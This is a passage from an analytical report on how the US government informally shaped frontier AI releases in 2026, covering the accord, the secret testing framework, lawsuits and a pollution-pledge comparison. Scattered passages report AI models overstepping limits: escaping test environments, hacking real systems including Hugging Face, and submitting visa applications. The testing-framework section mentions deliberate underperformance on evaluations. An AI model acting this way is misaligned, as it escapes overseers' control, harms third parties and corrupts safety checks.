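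The foundation's further claim, that the June order created the licensing regime, is less convincing. The order lets a developer offer its model for review but gives officials no power to stop a launch. Officials used export law against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, and they could have done either without the order.

The White House official was right about the law, since no statute requires an AI developer to get permission. According to Axios, the official also cited the June order. However, that order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only its section on frontier models.

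The word "granted" is much harder to defend. Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers. Smillie reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, so that account does not depend only on an unnamed source. The official may have meant that nobody issued a formal permit. That would be accurate, but it would not answer the critics, who were describing informal approval.

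The claim that companies decide is true in that OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June without breaking a known law, but it probably would have faced consequences. Anthropic had just lost two models after turning down an informal request, and by the end of July the head of export controls had told Congress that his bureau could do the same to a company that ignored the voluntary process.

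OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was de facto licensing, since the company waited for approval that no law required. In some ways this was worse for the company than formal licensing, where an applicant can read the criteria and usually appeal against a refusal. OpenAI could do neither. But it waited less than two weeks, and it could argue with the testers about what counted as a problem.

### Which later models took the same route

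The GPT-5.6 release alone does not establish that staging releases at the government's request is a regular practice. In later launches, other leading developers gave officials early access and started with a small group of users, but companies have not publicly attributed those limits to a government request.

| Model, 2026 | Government review before release | First users | Public reason for starting small |
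|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June | Yes | About 20 approved companies | A government request, along with OpenAI's own caution |
| Claude Sonnet 5, about the end of June | Not known | General release | Did not start small |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes | Members of an OpenAI access programme | OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Not known; Anthropic coordinated wider access with officials | Selected American organisations | Not clear |
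| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google was taking part in the voluntary process | Cybersecurity defenders | Further testing |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Not known | Members of a Google access programme | Fixing security flaws first |

The release of Sonnet 5 suggests that officials were concerned with the most capable models. Anthropic launched it while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were still unavailable to the public. The blog post *The Once and Future Fable* describes it as a fairly minor release, a cheaper and faster version of an existing model. This fits what the source told Axios about "Mythos-like" capability, but it makes the restriction on Terra harder to explain.

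Astra is the most useful comparison because it came from the same company two months later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, as the company's own framework required. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, by contrast, the government had asked for a delay.

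Officials also reviewed Astra. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He could have said this because OpenAI saw no real choice or because it welcomed the tests, and the company had given signs of both.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the company's precautions to the model's Critical rating and does not mention a government request. At least 27 days passed between the announced slowdown and the release, about twice as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI's own safety policy may therefore have delayed Astra longer than the White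 House delayed GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date to compare with.

Google went through similar steps with Gemini 4 Argon. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that Google unveiled the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, took part in the government's voluntary process, and planned to offer the model to paying subscribers next. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, says Google introduced Argon about two weeks before 28 October. If that refers to the wider release, Google limited access to Argon for about as long as access to GPT-5.6 was limited. Google then offered Carbon first through its Fairwind Program, which serves trusted cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments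 and enterprises*.

Developers had their own reasons to release models to a small group first. Anthropic gave defenders first access to Mythos in April, before the June order. Google and OpenAI can also sell early access as a service. The government may have made a staged release more attractive by rewarding companies with a smoother review, but launch announcements alone are not enough to separate that influence from the developers' own motives.

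There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. According to Fortune (2026), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended an August meeting at which officials presented their draft framework. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. xAI had agreed in May to government testing, but neither company is publicly known to have limited a launch because officials asked.

The White House finished its framework in August but did not publish it, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer skipped a step or had no model that qualified. Since June, no American developer is known to have released a model of Mythos's level after refusing to let officials see it first. Until one does, the expected consequences of refusing depend on how seriously companies take the example of Fable 5.

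## The unpublished testing framework and the September 2026 accord

When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, officials had no finished procedure for reviewing new models. The June order gave them until 1 August to write one, in the form of a voluntary testing framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents.

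Eight weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on how developers should police themselves. Trump posted the accord on social media that evening, but the framework stayed secret.

### What outsiders know about the framework

The order assigned drafting the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and companies also contributed. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts going, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. A company that wants those contracts has a reason to follow the framework even without being threatened.

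The order required the framework to include a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and a procedure for giving the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The public doesn't know how officials filled in the rest. Five companies attended the August briefing, and Google later took part in the voluntary process with Gemini 4 Argon, so at least six companies probably know some of the terms.

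The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News returned to the subject on 10 September, or by 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these had just caused a diplomatic problem, in the September dispute over British testing. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials were applying the framework or improvising.

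### What secrecy does to an expectation

A developer that hasn't seen the framework has to guess whether its model is covered. For the hypothetical company in the discussion of threats, a delay costs $40 million and complying avoids an expected loss of $90 million. If the company knew that officials would treat its model as covered, it would wait for the review. If it doesn't know, and officials punish only companies that skip a review they should have had, waiting avoids an expected loss of $90 million multiplied by the chance that the model is covered. That exceeds the cost of the delay only if the company puts the chance above about 44%.

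Secrecy can therefore produce both too little compliance and too much. A company that puts the chance at 30% will skip the review even if its model is covered, because waiting is worth only $27 million to it, while a company that puts the chance at 60% will wait even if its model is not covered.

The order lets a developer avoid the guesswork by asking the government about its model. That is easy for OpenAI, whose staff regularly deal with officials. A start-up may not know whom to ask, and a foreign developer may not want to show an unfinished model to an American intelligence agency.

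Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring compliance. METR could count the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues could score them, because the companies' promises were public. Nobody outside the talks can say what Google was required to do with Gemini 4 Argon, or whether it fully complied.

Officials can also ask different things of different companies. Some variation would be sensible, since a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one whose weights it has published. But officials could just as easily ask less of a company they like, and a rival that suspected this would have no public text to cite. Tim Wu's defence of agency threats is also weaker here because the framework is unpublished. Michael Powell announced his four internet freedoms in a speech, so every provider knew what the regulator expected.

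The government has good reasons to keep the test itself classified. If the questions leaked, they could end up in training data, and a high score would no longer show that a model could handle an unfamiliar target. A developer could also train its model to fail just enough questions to stay under the threshold. The questions may describe software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal which attacks worry the NSA most.

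These reasons apply to the questions and perhaps to the threshold, but they don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure, including how long a review takes, who sees the model, and whether a developer can contest the result. Trump's order disclosed the 30-day limit without revealing anything about the test.

### Four promises in under 400 words

The accord's full name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories besides Trump are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is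 now part of SpaceX.

The companies promised "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). The companies also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They would have an independent external auditor assess the controls and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

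Trump called the accord "morally binding". It set no dates, and the White House had announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step because it points towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The accord leaves room for both views, since it states that over time "it may make sense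 to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

On 3 December officials met the six companies again, and the White House published the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five of them, which fit the four promises as follows.

| Promise in the accord | Date set in December | Closest commitment from 2023 | What an outsider could verify |
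|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Red-teaming for similar dangers | Whether the company announces a roadmap |
| Staff who monitor model safety | Form a team by 31 December 2026 | A general promise to empower safety teams | Whether the company says it has a team |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Red-teaming by outsiders | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
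| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | None | Whether the committee exists, if the company discloses it |

The deadline for hiring auditors oddly falls a month before the deadline for having any standards for them to check. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so at best an auditor can confirm that the company meets them. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, but as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The directors may therefore have very little to review at their first meeting.

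### What dropped out after 2023

The accord covers much less than the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. None of its four points deals with sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who find flaws, or labelling AI-generated material. It also omits the promises to research risks to society and to build AI to help solve major problems.

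The most serious loss for outsiders is the promise to publish reports on what models can do and where they fail. All 16 signatories had kept that promise at least in part. Under the accord, auditors send their reports to a committee of the company's own directors.

The main security worry has also changed since 2023, when companies promised to protect their models from theft. In 2026 they promised to keep their models out of other people's computers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal test environments over the summer, and that some had hacked into real systems.

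The accord is stronger in two respects. It gives directors a role, which none of the 2023 commitments did, and a director who has read a bad audit will find it harder to claim ignorance later. It also now has dates, and the deadline was the part of the Seoul pledge that worked best.

### The task force behind the accord

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so one of the officials overseeing the accord also leads an agency that might be able to enforce parts of it. On the day of the signing, Trump had listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI but had not mentioned the commission.

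The task force soon went beyond the accord. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-month the task force had told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

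Incident reporting is not among the accord's four points. Officials added it as an expectation about two weeks after the signing, with a warning that named no sanction. Anthropic had little need of a named sanction to take the warning seriously, because it had lost two models to an export letter in June.

The threat of legislation also grew during the autumn. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. By the time the companies agreed to deadlines, Democrats had won the midterm elections, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said that AI regulation would be a top priority. Companies often make firmer promises when a law looks more likely. But the deadlines may simply follow the task force's timetable, since its 120-day period ends in mid-February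 if it began when the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

### Delays without a known request

Developers took several costly steps in the same months, but the timing alone does not show that the government caused them. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. It says it also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Rugaber and colleagues, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing.

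OpenAI's training was already on hold when Brockman signed the accord, so the signing can't have caused the pause. Public opinion and the talks before the signing might have had some influence. On the day of the signing, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress partly so that people would be less anxious.

Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would hold back its latest model for at least six weeks because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model. Six weeks is more than three times as long as OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If Amodei had given no reasons, the delay would look like strong evidence for the accord, because Anthropic had promised better controls in September and was now holding back a model until its controls improved.

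Johnson mentions no request from officials, but that is only weak evidence that nobody made one, because Amodei had a reason to present the delay as Anthropic's own choice. He wanted the delay to set an example for competitors, and he called for legislation that could let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed the government's request in June, when it disliked the result. Reports also attribute OpenAI's pauses to safety problems, not official requests, but either company could have faced private pressure that went unreported.

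Both companies had other reasons to be careful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Duball notes, warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI was facing a class action after one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Either company might have delayed a model that could break into computers even if the White House had no opinion about its release.

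### Neither document passes all four tests

| Test | Testing framework, August 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conduct | Developers let officials review models, but several had agreed to this before August | Too early to judge; no deadline had passed by 6 December |
| Costly to refuse | Probably, after the suspension of Fable 5 | No penalty named; Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, with no known consequences |
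| Checked | By officials, against terms the public can't read | By auditors the companies choose, who report to their boards |
| Reach and duration | Unclear which models it covers; depends on one president's order | Six companies; no end date |

The framework probably has more influence on a launch than the accord, because officials see the model before release and have shown that they can take one off the market. But that influence comes mostly from the export letter. Officials had already obtained a staged release of GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, so the framework may have added little except a more regular procedure.

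The accord will be easier to judge in January. If Anthropic has an auditor by then, that would be weak evidence of the accord's effect. In his announcement of 30 November, Amodei said METR and other outside evaluators had "employee-like access" to the company's models, according to Johnson, and Rugaber and colleagues note that signatories were already taking some of the promised steps. Illinois will also require independent audits of large developers from 2028, which gives companies a reason to start early. SpaceX is a better test because xAI dropped its commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards in August 2025. If SpaceX names an external auditor by 31 December and gives it real access to the models, the accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

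## What courts do with informal pressure and with broken pledges

Neither the testing framework nor the September 2026 accord gives anyone a right to sue, but disputes over informal expectations still reach the courts. Companies and others who lose out because of official pressure ask judges to stop it, and customers and state attorneys general sue companies over their promises.

### When a request becomes a threat

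The First Amendment allows officials to criticise a company, argue with it or ask it for a favour, but not to use threats to make it suppress speech, even if they never issue an order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it wrote to a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. It thanked the firm in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped supplying the listed titles, and four publishers sued.

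The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the commission was censoring books without any of the safeguards of a criminal trial.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same rule to an official with much more power, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She allegedly told them she had found technical violations across the industry but would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices held that, if this was true, the NRA had a valid claim even though Vullo had offered leniency instead of threatening a penalty. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that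 she was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that such conduct was unlawful.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had restricted similar posts before officials contacted them, and had their own reasons to continue. The plaintiffs could not connect particular restrictions to particular officials or show that the same thing would probably happen again. The Court therefore did not consider, as it had in the NRA's case, whether officials had gone too far.

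Under *Murthy*, an outsider has to prove in court what the company would have done without the government's request, which is hard because the company holds most of the evidence.

In *Vullo*, the Court found four questions useful for separating persuasion from coercion, though none is decisive. The table also applies them to the staged release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

| Question | *Vullo*, as the NRA told it | The GPT-5.6 request |
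|---|---|---|
| How much power did the official have over the target? | She could investigate and fine insurers | The White House offices that asked had little direct power, but the Commerce Department controls exports |
| Did the official hint at consequences? | Yes, by offering leniency | No known threat, but officials had just forced a rival's models offline |
| Did the target take it as a threat? | Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties | OpenAI agreed and objected publicly, but did not say that it feared punishment |
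| What were the words and tone? | A private offer, followed by official letters | Unpublished |

OpenAI could make a respectable argument on these questions, but it would have trouble showing that the case was about speech, because officials asked it to limit who could use a product, for security reasons. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. A threat over the political content of a model's output would be much closer to *Bantam Books*, so President Trump's call for all companies to reject "Marxism" in AI would be easier to challenge if he backed it with a penalty.

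### A phone call leaves little to review

A company that can't rely on a free speech claim would normally turn to the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets judges set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers, but generally only if those actions are final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a final action completes the agency's decision-making and either settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A request that a company may lawfully refuse does neither. The Act also does not cover the president, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Act's review provisions.

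Courts sometimes make an exception when an agency treats a supposedly optional document as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution for that reason. The 2026 testing framework might qualify if officials enforced it like a rule, but a challenger would first need to obtain the text.

A company that complies also has little reason to sue. OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 to the public, and a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer and annoyed the officials whose goodwill it needed. Customers who had to wait could have sued instead, and Sam Altman's public statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch would have given them unusually good evidence of causation. But they would have had the model by the time a judge considered the case.

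### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 after officials made a demand and then imposed a formal sanction. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred customers from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

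Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

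Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) identifies in its appeal brief, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
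| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | Late August: unlawful retaliation | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Latest known position | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; still undecided on 20 November |

Anthropic argued in a San Francisco court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, and the court largely agreed. In March, the court called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", although Semafor noted that the Pentagon remained free to use other contractors. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the court found in August that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

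The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April, they refused to suspend the second designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. At a later hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first, and that the government could stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

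The government's best argument was that a developer opposed to some military uses might build its objections into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this, writing that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

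The different wording of the two statutes may explain part of the split. An American supplier that insists on its contract terms is hard to call an adversary, but it is plainly a "person". Even so, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that it had other threats in mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

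The full D.C. Circuit may well take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Unless it does so again, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, even though Anthropic won in San Francisco.

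Hegseth's February deadline was informal pressure from a customer, but the designation was a formal sanction that courts could review. If Anthropic had accepted the contract term, probably no judge would have considered whether Hegseth should have demanded it. If he had quietly bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

If the Washington ruling stands, a defence official can point to a lawful way of excluding a supplier that refuses a future request, which raises the chance of a sanction (p0 in the earlier inequality) for any developer with military business. A court victory may also come too late. The 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

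### When a safety promise becomes a deception claim

A company can be sued over its own promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. The FTC does not need to show that any law required the promised conduct. State laws work similarly, and state attorneys general can enforce them without waiting for the federal government to act.

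Regulators and activists have used these laws against voluntary promises before. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor, a transatlantic privacy framework that companies joined by choice. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

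An AI pledge would need to be fairly specific to support claims like these. A court could hardly find that a company had broken a promise to "prioritise" safety research. But if a company says that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and it skips the test, the statement is false. Promises about the future are harder to use because a company can sincerely change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause development, which makes it harder to argue that the company misled anyone afterwards. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", as xAI did in its safety framework.

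Florida has made safety promises part of a deception case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Altman, alleges that the company pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on AI alignment but gave it only 1% to 2%. It also alleges that OpenAI's safety framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but that the company tested GPT-4o for one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google model. One deception claim is that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

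These allegations are a small part of a complaint mainly about harm to users, especially children. The state's factual allegations do not mention the White House or Seoul commitments, even though OpenAI signed both. Florida may have preferred to cite advertisements because it is easier to argue that they influenced customers, few of whom would have read the commitments before choosing a chatbot.

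The possible penalties are much larger than the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and says that ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a court counted one violation for each of one million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Courts have discretion and would be unlikely to go that far, but some settlements are large. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety shortly before eight more states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

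Those eight states filed separate cases on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

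Florida had already gone further, asking on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. But OpenAI says the pause began eight days before the motion, so the motion can't have caused it.

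The FTC is also investigating. It demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the commission is not known to have charged any company with breaking an AI safety pledge.

### What other developers do as evidence of care

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence without showing that the developer deceived anyone. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges and juries often look at what others in the industry do, so a voluntary practice can help set the legal standard once enough companies adopt it.

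A company that follows industry practice can still be liable. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a tug company had lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Its tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Hardly any other tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the company liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Common practice among AI developers is clearer on publishing safety frameworks than on when to withhold a model. Most of the Seoul signatories have published a framework, so a plaintiff could fairly ask why a large developer had none. But only half of those frameworks contain all the main elements of the pledge. A plaintiff who argues that a careful developer would have withheld a particular model will struggle to show that others would have done so.

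A company can also take on a duty by promising to protect people, particularly if they rely on the promise. In its negligence claim, Florida says that OpenAI assumed its duties "voluntarily", but the state connects those duties to selling ChatGPT there and does not name a particular pledge.

Even a clear breach may not make a developer liable, because the plaintiff must also prove causation. Suppose a developer skips a test that competitors run, and the test would have had a 30% chance of revealing the flaw that later hurt someone. Under the usual standard, the plaintiff must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so at 30% the claim fails. Poor records of what the developer tested would make causation harder to prove.

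### The California suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a business can be liable for practices that other laws forbid. They say the unlawful practices include building artificial general intelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance.

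Their central evidence is what the companies' leaders have said about the danger. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) mentions Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such a warning is not a promise, so the suit differs from a claim that a company broke its pledges. The suit could still affect what companies disclose voluntarily, since a chief executive who expects candid warnings to appear in a complaint may stop giving them.

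The nonprofits have to show that the companies' conduct injured them. They say they diverted resources from other work, which California's highest court accepted as an injury in 2023 in a case brought by a doctors' association. Winning on the merits looks harder because California has already legislated on frontier models in SB 53, which does not ban them. The companies can argue that a judge should not use a general business law to impose a halt that legislators did not impose. The claims about hacking are probably stronger because they concern conduct that the law already restricts.

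No court had ruled on any of this by 13 November. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit, first reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The same companies also face claims that they are moving too fast. If the suit over the alleged agreement succeeded, competitors would have a reason to avoid making safety pledges together.

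### What courts would stop, ignore or enforce

| Expectation | Could a court stop the government? | Could a court hold a company to it? |
|---|---|---|
| A permit scheme with no statute behind it | Very likely | No |
| A threat over a model's political opinions | Probably, if someone can prove the threat and the harm | No |
| A private request to delay or share a model | Rarely, because it is not a final action and companies usually agree | Not by itself |
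| A formal sanction after a refusal | Sometimes; Anthropic has won once and lost once | Yes, while the sanction is in force |
| An international declaration | There is nothing to stop | No |
| A company's specific public promise | Only if officials coerced the company into making it | Possibly, as deception |
| A precaution that most developers take | Not applicable | Possibly, as evidence in a negligence case |

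Courts are best at stopping the government when it acts openly and formally. They can do little about a request like the one for GPT-5.6, which clearly changed a launch. Officials who want to avoid judicial review therefore have a reason to keep their requests private and unwritten, and companies have little reason to challenge those requests in court.

The White House, Seoul and September 2026 pledges could have more legal effect than their signatories expected, but only where they are precise. A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is easier to litigate than one to maintain "robust internal controls". No court is known to have held an AI developer liable for breaking a safety pledge. Florida's case against OpenAI could produce one of the first relevant rulings, though a judge could decide it on advertising and harm to children without ruling on the company's safety promises.

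## Pollution pledges of the 1990s, measured against companies that did not sign

Economists who studied the US pollution pledges of the 1990s could estimate what companies would have done without a pledge, which is rarely possible for AI. Since 1987, manufacturers had been required by law to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they had pledged to reduce them. Researchers could therefore compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed, before and after the pledge. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison when they scored AI companies, because they had no earlier scores and no non-signatories.

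### Half the pollution, a year early

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, its first voluntary programme. It asked companies to cut their combined releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. Companies could choose their own targets, and some made only general promises. Participants got certificates and good publicity, and there was no penalty for refusing to join or dropping out.

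EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participants, which made up 13% of the eligible companies but accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. National releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. Between 1988 and 1995, participants cut their releases by 64%, compared with 40% for non-participants.

That gap of 24 percentage points greatly overstates what the pledge achieved. The United States was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals anyway under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The 1988 baseline also let companies count cuts they had made before the EPA invited them. Almost a third of the participants' reduction came between 1988 and 1990. The agency's totals give these average yearly cuts:

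| | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, during the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year | 3.8 points faster |
| Non-participants | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year | 4.9 points faster |

Participants cut pollution faster than non-participants during the programme, but they had also done so before it, and non-participants' rate of reduction increased slightly more. These totals can't show that the pledge failed, because the baseline covers only two years and the figures aren't adjusted for differences in company size and industry. Statistical studies tried to account for those differences.

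### Why two studies disagreed

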